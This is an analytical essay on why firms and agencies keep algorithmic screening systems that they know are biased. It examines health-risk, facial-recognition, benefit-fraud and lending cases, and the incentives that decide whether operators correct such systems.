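# Why firms keep screening systems they know are biased, and what changes their incentives

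## What it means for an operator to know that its screening system is biased

A screening system is software that scores, ranks or filters people so that a decision-maker can accept them, reject them or look at them more closely. Employers use these systems to sort job applications, lenders to decide who gets credit, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and public agencies to choose which claims to inspect. *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias* (Cowgill and Tucker, 2019) cites a 2012 newspaper estimate that the share of large companies using résumé filters was "in the high 90% range". The organisation that builds a system is its developer, and the one that uses it on applicants or claimants is its deployer. "Operator" here means whichever of them decides whether to keep or change the system.

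Many screening systems treat some groups worse than others, and some operators have measured this in their own software and kept using it. Their reasons for doing so, and what would make them stop, depend on what they know. "Biased" covers several faults, and an operator can know that a gap between groups exists without knowing what causes it or what it costs.

### From training data to decision

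Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, point out that "the algorithm" is really two programs, a trainer and a screener. The trainer uses records of past cases to produce the screener. Each record holds a set of features (income, job history, diagnoses) and an outcome. The outcome that the developer chooses to predict, such as whether a borrower defaulted or how long an employee stayed, is the target variable. The trainer searches for the rule that best predicts the target from the features. The screener applies that rule to a new applicant and returns a score, such as a 12% chance of default. Somebody sets a threshold, and people on the wrong side of it get a refusal, an inspection or a closer look from a human reviewer.

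Any threshold produces two sorts of error. A false positive is a person whom the system flags although the predicted event would not have happened, and a false negative is a person whom it passes although the event does happen. Suppose a lender scores 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 would default, and refuses the 150 with the highest scores. If 60 of those 150 would have defaulted, the other 90 are false positives, and the 40 defaulters who got loans are false negatives. The false positive rate is 90 out of the 900 people who would have repaid, or 10%. The false negative rate is 40 out of 100, or 40%. A stricter lender would catch more defaulters and turn away more good borrowers. (Where the target is something desirable, such as good performance in a job, the labels swap, and the capable applicant who gets a rejection is the false negative.)

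The lender loses money on the 40 bad loans, but the harm from refusing the 90 creditworthy applicants falls on the applicants. The lender also never finds out about those 90, because people without loans cannot show that they would have repaid. This gap in the data is known as selective labels.

### Three faults that share a name

The simplest fault is misprediction: the system gets its own target wrong for one group. A common check is calibration. If R is the score and Y the target, then a system is calibrated across two groups A and B when

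E[Y | R, A] = E[Y | R, B],

meaning that people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. If women with a 12% default score actually default 8% of the time and men with that score 12% of the time, the lender is overcharging or refusing women by mistake, and losing good business as it does so.

A system can be calibrated and still fail another test for bias. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known dispute of this kind. The news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, of racial discrimination because its error rates differed by race. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that its scores were calibrated. Both could be right, because no system can have both calibrated scores and equal error rates except in special cases, such as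 perfect prediction or groups with the same underlying rate of the outcome. So an operator that reports "no bias" may simply have picked the measure on which its system does well, and unequal error rates are not necessarily evidence of misprediction.

The next fault is in the target. A developer can only train a system on recorded outcomes, and what the operator wants to predict is often not recorded. An employer wants good employees but has records of who got promoted, and a hospital wants to find sick patients but has records of what patients cost. If the recorded outcome, Y, is a bad proxy for what the operator wants to predict, H, the system can be perfectly calibrated for Y and badly miscalibrated for H, and its accuracy statistics will not show the problem.

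The remaining case is a conflict of aims, where the target suits the operator well enough but is at odds with what the law requires or the public wants. A lender that cares only about profit, for example, may see nothing wrong with a model that predicts profit accurately but excludes a group the law protects.

Economists define bias more narrowly than everyday usage does. Cowgill and Tucker define it as unequal productivity across groups at the margin, so if hiring is unbiased, the last man and the last woman hired should be equally productive. This test, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker, can detect mispredictions, and also bad proxies if the analyst can measure what the firm ought to be maximising. It cannot detect a conflict of aims, because it takes the firm's objective as given. Cowgill and Tucker concede that the choice of objective may be highly subjective, and that for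 many white-collar jobs there may be no correct choice.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, call the last two faults value misspecification, meaning that the objective written into the system differs from what the relevant people value. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare it to a contract that fails to cover every contingency. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Nobody writes one, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some of what matters. Designers of AI systems face similar obstacles. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and they count bias in machine learning among the alignment problems.

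Two of the reasons they list matter most for screening. One is engineering cost, where a designer may deliberately choose not to spend more effort on specifying the objective. The other is planned iteration, where the designer releases an imperfect objective now and means to revise it once better information arrives. Both are respectable reasons for a gap, on the day of release, between what the system optimises and what it is supposed to serve. Neither explains why the gap would stay open after somebody has measured it. Once the operator has measured the gap or been told about it, the misspecification is *known*, and the operator can no longer offer the excuse of not having foreseen it.

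Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where a system serves its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it serves the goals of society, including everyone the system affects. A system that uses a bad proxy for its operator's goals fails at direct alignment, while one that serves those goals when they conflict with society's fails only at social alignment. They treat unfair discrimination against job or loan applicants as an externality, a harm to people who never agreed to bear it, like pollution.

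In Korinek and Balwit's examples, the type of alignment failure can depend on the operator's attitude. Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, and political polarisation rises. If he is dismayed, Korinek and Balwit class the case as a failure of direct alignment, because he specified too narrow a goal. If he finds out and does not change course, they class the same model with the same effects as a failure of social alignment. Their résumé-screening example is harder to classify. Ted leaves race out of his training data to avoid racial bias, but the system infers it from names, addresses and colleges. Korinek and Balwit attribute this to faulty implementation. But if Ted trained the system on past hiring decisions, it may have predicted those decisions very well, in which case the fault is in the choice of what to predict.

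### Predicting cost in place of need

The best-documented bad target comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial system that picks patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Outsiders can seldom look inside such products, but this team had the inputs, the scores, the objective and the patients' later health for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

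At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. The researchers then simulated a fairer list by swapping healthier white patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it, until the marginal patients were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (The article's abstract calls these the percentages "of Black patients receiving additional help", which invites a misreading; they describe the make-up of the group, and not a Black patient's chance of getting in.)

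The system predicted the next year's medical spending without using race, and its predictions were close to calibrated. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But about $1,801 less a year is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of cost was bound to understate Black patients' need. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the spending gap to barriers such as transport and time off work, to how the health system treats Black patients, and to how much those patients trust it.

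To see how much the target mattered, the team trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. "Avoidable cost" means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The percentages are for patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile on each model.

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
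|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Whether this is a bad proxy or a conflict of aims depends on what the hospital wanted, and the table suggests some of each. Cost is a defensible target because the programme exists partly to save money. But care management saves money by preventing crises, not by reducing spending across the board, so even a hospital that cared only about its budget would have had good reason to predict avoidable cost instead. That change alone raises the Black share from 14.1% to 21.0%. A budget-minded hospital and the public could honestly disagree about the further change that raises it to 26.7%.

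Doctors made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2%, compared with the 18.3% that a random draw within each score band would have produced. This weakens a defence that the developer later used.

The developer was Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, and the product was called Impact Pro. In private, Optum cooperated with the researchers. After they made contact, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients in its national data and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same predictors and training process, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The researchers described an unpaid collaboration to build the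 improvement into a future version, and PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* also reported that Optum was working with them on a remedy.

In public, however, UnitedHealth defended its model, saying that the researchers had found it "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. Optum called the study's conclusions misleading because health systems also use data other than cost to choose patients, as Morse reported for Healthcare Finance News. The company also said that the doctor's own knowledge of the patient matters most, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The first defence is true, but nobody had accused the model of predicting cost badly. The appeal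 to doctors reasonably describes how hospitals ought to use the score, but doctors at the one hospital that the researchers could examine had corrected only a small part of the gap.

New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the product was not discriminatory or to stop using it. The public record does not make clear whether Optum ever shipped the corrected target. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to the US Senate Finance Committee, Obermeyer (2024) said that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today", but did not name them. He added that many developers still sell cost predictors as measures of "health risks" or "health needs". By then, the finding of bias and the evidence that a simple change of target removed most of it were more than four years old.

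### Measuring a disparity, and what the measure leaves out

Most operators do not have data like that. They can usually compute a disparity, which is a difference between groups in selection rates or error rates, whatever its cause. The standard summary is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the comparison group's. If an employer interviews 30% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) attributes the four-fifths rule to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under this rule, every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most-selected group's, so the employer would have to interview at least 40% of Black applicants.

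The ratio of selection rates is only a warning sign, and it can suggest bias against the wrong group. Black patients made up about 11.9% of the sample in the health-care study and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so a Black patient was about 1.6 times as likely as a white patient to qualify. The four-fifths rule covers employment, but an auditor who applied it to this programme would have found white patients at a disadvantage, with a ratio of 0.63. Selection rates did not reveal the bias against Black patients because those patients were so much sicker to begin with.

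The legal test in the United States also involves more than the ratio. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended that effect. In employment cases, the claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a substantial disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or practice that meets the same business need with a smaller disparity, and showing that the employer has refused to adopt it.

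An operator may know that a disparity exists without knowing its cause. Kleinberg and colleagues list several possibilities. The screening rule may use the protected characteristic directly or optimise poorly, or its objective or inputs may disadvantage a group. A disparity can also arise without any fault in the system if the groups differ on average in the outcome itself, perhaps because one had worse schools years earlier. To tell these causes apart, an operator needs the training data, the objective and the freedom to run the screener on altered inputs. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that examining software in this way is far easier than questioning a human recruiter, provided that someone has kept the records. An operator that rents a closed product may have none of those records.

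An operator that knows the cause of a disparity may still not know what the disparity costs it. One lender may establish that its model understates the creditworthiness of some group but have no idea how much profit it is forgoing. Another may know quite precisely that a fairer model would cost it money. They have the same kind of bias report but very different reasons to act on it. The lending platform Upstart, the police and a benefits agency all had measurements of a disparity when they kept their systems, so ignorance of the disparity cannot fully explain why they kept them.

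### The correction condition

One line of accounting sets out the choice. An operator that looks only to its own interests will correct a system when

V + pL + R > C.

- V is the change in the value of the operator's decisions, judged by the operator's own goals. It may be negative.
- pL is the expected legal loss that the correction avoids: the probability p of suffering the loss, times its size L.
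- R is the sales and reputation gained.
- C is the cost of making the change, including data, engineering, testing and delay.

This condition is a way to keep track of costs and benefits. Nobody has estimated it, and its terms are not independent, since a scandal that damages sales also invites lawsuits. It helps show which term has to change before a firm will correct its system. Suppose a corrected model would cost a lender $2 million to build, lose it $1 million in profitable decisions and win it $0.5 million in new business, but would prevent a lawsuit that could cost it $20 million. The lender corrects the model only if p, the chance of that lawsuit, exceeds (C − V − R) / L, which is (2 + 1 − 0.5) / 20, or 12.5%. If its lawyers put the chance at 5%, the lender knowingly keeps the biased model.

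The sign of V depends largely on the fault. Correcting a misprediction should usually make V positive, since the operator has been making mistakes at its own expense. This is why Cowgill and Tucker claim that firms have profit motives to reduce bias even without fines or bad publicity, and that they more often fail to do so because they lack awareness, expertise or data. V is also positive when the fault is a bad proxy, but an operator that judges its success by the proxy will see a loss. For example, a hospital that tracked only spending would see its top-risk group's share of total costs drop from 16.5% to 12.1% and conclude that the new model was worse. With a conflict of aims, V is negative by definition, and only pL and R can outweigh it. Cowgill and Tucker allow for this case too, noting that conceptions of fairness that go beyond reducing bias in their sense are not profitable.

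The condition also gives different results for developers and deployers. A hospital gains V when it finds the right patients, while the developer pays most of C and benefits only if hospitals will pay more for the better product or drop the worse one. The condition has no separate term for harm to the patients or applicants themselves, so that harm counts for the operator only through L, if a court acts on it, or through R, if customers do.

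## Three operators that measured a disparity and kept the system

The British police, the UK benefits department and the American lending platform Upstart each kept a screening system after tests showed that it treated groups unequally. The police could correct theirs by changing a setting, but they believed the change produced fewer leads. The benefits department promised a correction and kept using its system in the meantime. Upstart accepted most of an outside monitor's recommendations but refused the part that would have made its predictions slightly less accurate.

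### Police searches of custody photographs

UK police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera or a doorbell, with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The photographs are in the Police National Database, which all forces share. Officers run about 25,000 of these searches a month with software from the company Cognitec, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing.

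The software scores how alike two faces are and returns the closest matches above a threshold. A trained operator checks these candidates, and an investigating officer reviews any match the operator confirms. If the person in the picture is not in the database, every candidate is someone else who looks similar. The bias therefore endangers people with a custody photograph, including some whom the police released without charge, rather than the person in the picture.

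The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software. In tests reported in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers to search about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. In the table, the true positive rate is the share of searches for people in the set that returned the right person. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the set that returned somebody.

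| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

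(The four right-hand columns give false positive rates.)

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches almost a hundred times as often as searches for white women. At 0.70 the ratio was only about five, but the errors affected far more people. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software found 97.9% of the Asian subjects who were in the set, 91.3% of the white subjects and 86.9% of the Black subjects. A missed match leaves a suspect unidentified, while a false match can put an innocent person under investigation.

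The laboratory also estimated who would appear at the top of these false lists if the pictures matched the demographic mix of police arrests. White men made up about 69% of the arrests but 29% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. Black women made up 1% of the arrests and 9% of the wrong top candidates. Unlike the test set, the real database does not hold equal numbers from each group, so the real proportions will differ.

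Sarah Jones said in a parliamentary answer, *Police* (2026), that the Home Office had the first results in March 2024 and its ministers learned of the bias that October. Wilding and Boffey, drawing on internal documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which it said significantly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

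The fall from 56% to 14% counts all possible matches, so it doesn't show how many correct matches were lost. In the laboratory, moving from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 in every 100 correct matches. If the police moved to 0.90 and the laboratory's accuracy held in practice, only about 15% of searches had a right answer to find (0.14 / 0.919), and nearly three-quarters of the searches that used to return something had returned only the wrong people. The police probably lost more correct matches than the laboratory did, because images from real cameras are often worse. But a force that judges the software by its number of leads, without asking how many were right, is using a bad proxy, as a hospital does when it measures need by spending.

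In the correction condition, C was close to zero because the police only had to change a setting. V was negative by the police's own measure, even though the fault was a misprediction. Raising the threshold for everyone removes good matches along with bad ones. A more accurate algorithm could remove mostly bad ones, but it would cost more and take longer. The police also had little reputation at stake while the findings stayed private. The data protection regulator, the ICO, did not hear about the bias until late November 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did, and called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

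The chiefs' lead for the database defended the reversal, telling DESIblitz that the decision "was not taken lightly and was made to best protect the public", and also pointed to existing safeguards and reissued training. The Home Office pointed to the officers who check every match. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

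The Home Office said that the bias arises "in a limited set of circumstances" and that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the true positive rate reaches 99% only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the false positive rate for Black women is roughly 10% or more. The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell the journalists which threshold the police now use.

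Human review does catch errors, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But forces may not recognise or report every error, and nobody knows how many people police have questioned after a false match. In November 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators did not know they should treat a match as intelligence to check before acting, not as evidence. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on a match and acted inappropriately, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

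The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant variation between demographic groups. It chose IDEMIA to supply the algorithm for a new national facial matching service and planned operational tests for early 2026. It is unclear whether the replacement is in use. The inspectors still found that the algorithm wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often, which suggests that forces were using the old one during the inspection. In the same month, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) said that the government would legislate for an independent body with power to enforce standards.

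### A fraud model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment arrives. In 2024–25 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion. It used to require a face-to-face appointment before paying one. After applications moved online, the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, counted 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in about eighteen months, worth between £98 million and £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*).

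Since 2021 a model has estimated the probability that each request is fraudulent, using patterns in the outcomes of earlier requests. A DWP employee reviews the high-risk requests and approves or declines them. The employee does not see the score or learn that the model made the referral, and the queue also includes some randomly chosen requests. These measures are a sensible guard against staff deferring to the software.

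DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published in July 2025, covers the previous financial year. It compares how often the model referred people in different groups and how often those referrals were correct. It counts a referral as correct if the employee declined the advance. In the table, 1.00 means parity with the comparison group.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative chance of referral | Relative chance that a referral was correct |
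|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely as the comparison group to be referred, but made up only 0.1% of the data.

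The department treated a result as good when the two ratios moved in the same direction. On this test, the model did well for younger claimants, couples and people who reported an illness, and badly for claimants aged 45 and over and for non-UK nationals. The department conceded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

This test is too lenient towards some errors. If 40 of every 100 referrals of single claimants were correct, fewer than 10 of every 100 referrals of couples would be. The department counted this as a success because the model also referred couples slightly less often. The ratios are averages, so borderline cases may differ, but such a large gap in accuracy deserved further investigation.

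The figures for non-UK nationals are harder to judge. Referrals of non-UK nationals were correct about as often as referrals of UK nationals, but non-UK nationals were about 2.3 times as likely to have a request referred and then approved. As in the COMPAS dispute, the model passes one reasonable test and fails another. A referral counted as correct if an employee declined the request, so any bias in those decisions would carry over into the measure.

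Age was the only legally protected characteristic the department could test. Too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional equality questions, so the department did not measure disparities by race, sex or disability. Trendall quotes Amnesty International telling a parliamentary committee that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

Even so, the department judged it "reasonable and proportionate" to keep using the model, with "minimal concerns" about discrimination. It argued that the model finds fraud about three times as effectively as random selection and delays legitimate payments very little, and that a person always makes the decision.

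The fraud rate among the model's referrals was 2.9 times the rate in a random control sample. That sample must have reflected the ordinary mix of requests, since the ratio could not have exceeded 2 if half the sample had been high-risk. The ratio is good evidence that the model has some predictive value, but it does not show how many referrals are mistaken. If 5% of random requests were fraudulent, 14.5% of the model's referrals would be fraudulent and 85.5% would be legitimate. Random selection is also the wrong comparison for deciding whether to correct the model, because the alternative was a better model.

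The delay was also short for most people. When an employee approved a request that the model had referred, payment arrived a median of one day after the request, while requests that no fraud control had flagged were usually paid the same day. But the median does not reflect the longest waits, and an extra day matters more to claimants who need the money for food or rent. Human review protects claimants from automatic refusal but not from the referral itself, because it begins only after the model has flagged them.

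The direct savings were not large either. The department's most senior official told Parliament that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. The department's other controls and the deterrence of fraud may have saved much more, and the department says the model helped to more than halve the estimated scale of the problem. The department did not tell Trendall whether the model had saved more than it cost to build and run.

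Here a correction should benefit the department as well as claimants, because each mistaken referral wastes an employee's time. V would therefore be positive for a model that made fewer of them. The department accepted this and promised to retrain the model. But to assess whether to keep using the existing model, the department compared it with random checks or with checking everybody. By that comparison, almost any model with some predictive value is worth keeping until a replacement is ready.

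It is unclear whether the retraining has happened. In a December 2025 transparency record, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP wrote that it retrains the model when a fairness assessment identifies disparities. It withheld many technical details because, it said, they could help fraudsters. In April 2026, Trendall understood that an assessment later that year would include details of the retraining.

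In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, closed its own inquiry into the model. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the IMA was satisfied that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". It refers to the July 2025 fairness assessment and mentions no later one. This assurance concerns the model's inputs, but other features of a claim can carry much of the same information as nationality. Leaving nationality out does not explain why the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often.

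### Upstart and the size of an acceptable loss

Upstart's software predicts how likely an applicant is to default on a loan or repay it early, and uses both predictions to estimate how much cash the loan will bring in. The estimate helps determine who gets a loan and at what interest rate. Banks and investors provide the money and pay Upstart a fee when an applicant accepts a loan. The software uses some unconventional data, including where applicants went to college.

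In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued in a report that lenders who use such data charge graduates of historically Black colleges more. Upstart disputed the findings. It later made an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending model. Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' admission-test scores to grouping them by their graduates' incomes, with an adjustment that made colleges it classed as minority-serving equal to other colleges on average.

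Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) reported that the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants' approvals was below 0.90, the monitor's warning line, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule. The monitor did not find price differences above its threshold for concern, or evidence that individual inputs were close substitutes for race, sex or age.

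The monitor then searched for less discriminatory alternatives by dropping different combinations of inputs and retuning the model. It measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, where lower is better, and focused on two candidates, Model 2 and Model 4.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Effect on adverse impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
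| Change in number of loans accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in funders' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor thought Model 2 was likely a viable alternative and rejected Model 4 as too inaccurate. Upstart had updated its system by the time the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor recommended a method for choosing future models instead of asking Upstart to adopt Model 2. Upstart and the monitor could not agree on that method.

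As a hypothetical example, suppose the existing model has an accuracy score of 0.800, where higher is better, but could easily score 0.010 higher or lower on a different set of borrowers. The monitor would accept a fairer model whose average score fell between 0.790 and 0.810, so an alternative scoring 0.794 would pass. The reasoning is that Upstart was willing to use the existing model knowing it might score 0.794, so it could hardly call that score inadequate for its business.

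Upstart preferred to measure the gap between the two models directly. It tested both on the same borrowers, so that a set of people whose behaviour was unusually hard to predict lowered both scores and left the gap almost unchanged:

| Set of borrowers | Existing model | Alternative | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.790 | 0.784 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.800 | 0.795 | 0.005 |
| C | 0.810 | 0.803 | 0.007 |
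| Average | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.006 |

The scores vary much more than the gap does. If Upstart estimates the gap at 0.006 plus or minus 0.002, the plausible range excludes zero, so the alternative is less accurate on this kind of data and fails Upstart's test.

Upstart's method is the better way to find out whether one model is more accurate than another, but with enough data it can detect a difference too small to matter. Since developers tune the existing model to do well on the chosen score, a fairer alternative will usually do at least slightly worse on it, although some researchers question whether fairness must reduce accuracy. Relman Colfax, the monitor, warned in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that a firm that insists on equal performance from a fairer model would rarely if ever adopt one, and that its testing could become "window-dressing".

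The monitor's method has a weakness too. The accuracy loss it permits depends on how uncertain the accuracy score is, not on how much money the loss would cost. The less data a lender has, the wider the range of uncertainty and the larger the loss it would have to accept, so a lender with plenty of data could reject even a small loss. The monitor calculated a range of 10 points from five rounds of testing, and about 5 points with the fifteen rounds Upstart used. Model 2's loss of 4.8 points only just falls within the narrower range.

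It matters more whether a loss of that size has practical consequences. The monitor trained simpler versions of the models on older loans and tested them on loans from a later period. The fairer version was 8.9 points worse on loans from the original period but only 0.4 points worse on the later ones. This suggests that much of the less fair version's apparent advantage may disappear when conditions change. The evidence is limited because the monitor could not use Upstart's full model and had used some information from the later period to choose which inputs to remove. The monitor also found that Model 2 was about as good as the existing model at predicting defaults alone.

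Upstart typically does not replace a model to gain less than one point on the error score, because the improvement does not justify the cost of an update. So it already accepts some small losses of accuracy, though a loss of 4.8 points may be too large. Relman Colfax noted that other lenders set a tolerance in advance, such as a 5% deterioration in a standard accuracy measure.

The banks and investors would bear the estimated 3.6% fall in expected profit, which is not trivial. Upstart would collect more fees because more people would accept loans, but its funders might leave if their returns disappointed them. Upstart's main defence was that its business depends on accurate predictions, because its funders are sensitive to accuracy.

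However, the true cost may be lower than 3.6%. The calculation assumed that the existing model's predictions were correct, so it gave an alternative no credit for identifying a good borrower whom the existing model had misjudged. Because of selective labels, it also left out rejected applicants who would have repaid. The monitor's tests suggested that the existing model overestimates default.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, found no proof of a legal violation and drew no conclusion about whether Upstart had complied with the law. It thought a court would likely accept an alternative such as Model 2 as meeting Upstart's needs, but acknowledged that a court could instead require an alternative to be as accurate as the existing model.

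By March 2024 Upstart had adopted nearly all the monitor's other recommendations, including better tests for disparate impact before every model update and a search for alternatives whenever a ratio fell below 0.90. It had also developed a search technique that it considered more effective, but generally planned to use it only when the ratio fell below 0.80, because of the operating cost. In a joint announcement with the two advocacy groups, Upstart (2024) said that its own measures "achieve the same fairness objectives as those recommended by the Monitor". The monitor did not verify this, and its work ended with that report.

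### Operators that withdrew a tool

Other operators have responded to evidence of bias by abandoning a tool or part of it. Amazon started building a tool to rate job applicants' CVs in 2014. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool had been trained on a decade of applications, mostly from men, and marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Engineers removed that effect but could not be sure the tool would not discriminate in other ways, and Amazon disbanded the team. HireVue, which sells software for assessing video interviews, announced in 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. A privacy group had filed a complaint about it with US regulators, and the company said the visual data added little to what it could learn from applicants' words.

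Amsterdam tried harder to repair its system. The city built a model to select welfare applications for investigation and adjusted it after finding that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. Amsterdam abandoned the model after a live pilot. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the pilot showed bias against different groups, and the model did not clearly outperform the city's caseworkers.

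Essex Police is a closer comparison with the custody-photograph case. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the force paused its live facial recognition, which scans the faces of passers-by, after academics found that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other groups. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force paused before the regulator's audit. So a police force can choose to go without a facial recognition tool, at least for a time.

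These examples are weak evidence that operators will give up something valuable for fairness. Amazon's tool had other problems and often recommended unqualified people, HireVue said it lost little by dropping facial analysis, and Amsterdam's model had not proved useful. These operators gave up little V by withdrawing their tools, while the police and Upstart believed they had much more to lose.

These cases also cannot show how often operators keep or withdraw a biased system. Two of the three that kept one are public bodies, which face parliamentary questions and equality duties, and the third let a monitor examine its model and publish the results. A private firm that measures a disparity and says nothing does not appear in the public record unless there is a leak or a lawsuit, such as Mobley v. Workday, in which a job applicant sued the software company Workday. Firms that quietly fix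 their systems are missing too, so the known cases cannot show which response is more common.

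## Accurate statistical discrimination: when unequal treatment raises profit

Upstart defended its lending model on the ground that a fairer version would predict slightly less well. Economists described this kind of conflict decades before lenders used machine learning. In their theory, an employer who dislikes nobody, and who has estimated every group's productivity correctly, can still earn more by treating two applicants with the same score differently because they belong to different groups. This is accurate statistical discrimination. (If the employer's beliefs about a group are mistaken, the discrimination is inaccurate, and correcting it should pay.)

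In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker analysed in the 1950s, an employer dislikes hiring members of some group and will give up profit to avoid them. Becker therefore expected competition to work against such employers. As the survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) explains, a worker's identity enters directly into what this employer gains from hiring. In statistical theories, the employer cares only about productivity and uses identity as a clue to it, so an accurate statistical discriminator sacrifices no profit. Software trained to copy a prejudiced recruiter would reproduce the recruiter's tastes, but a system can discriminate statistically without any prejudice in its training data.

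### Equal scores, unequal estimates

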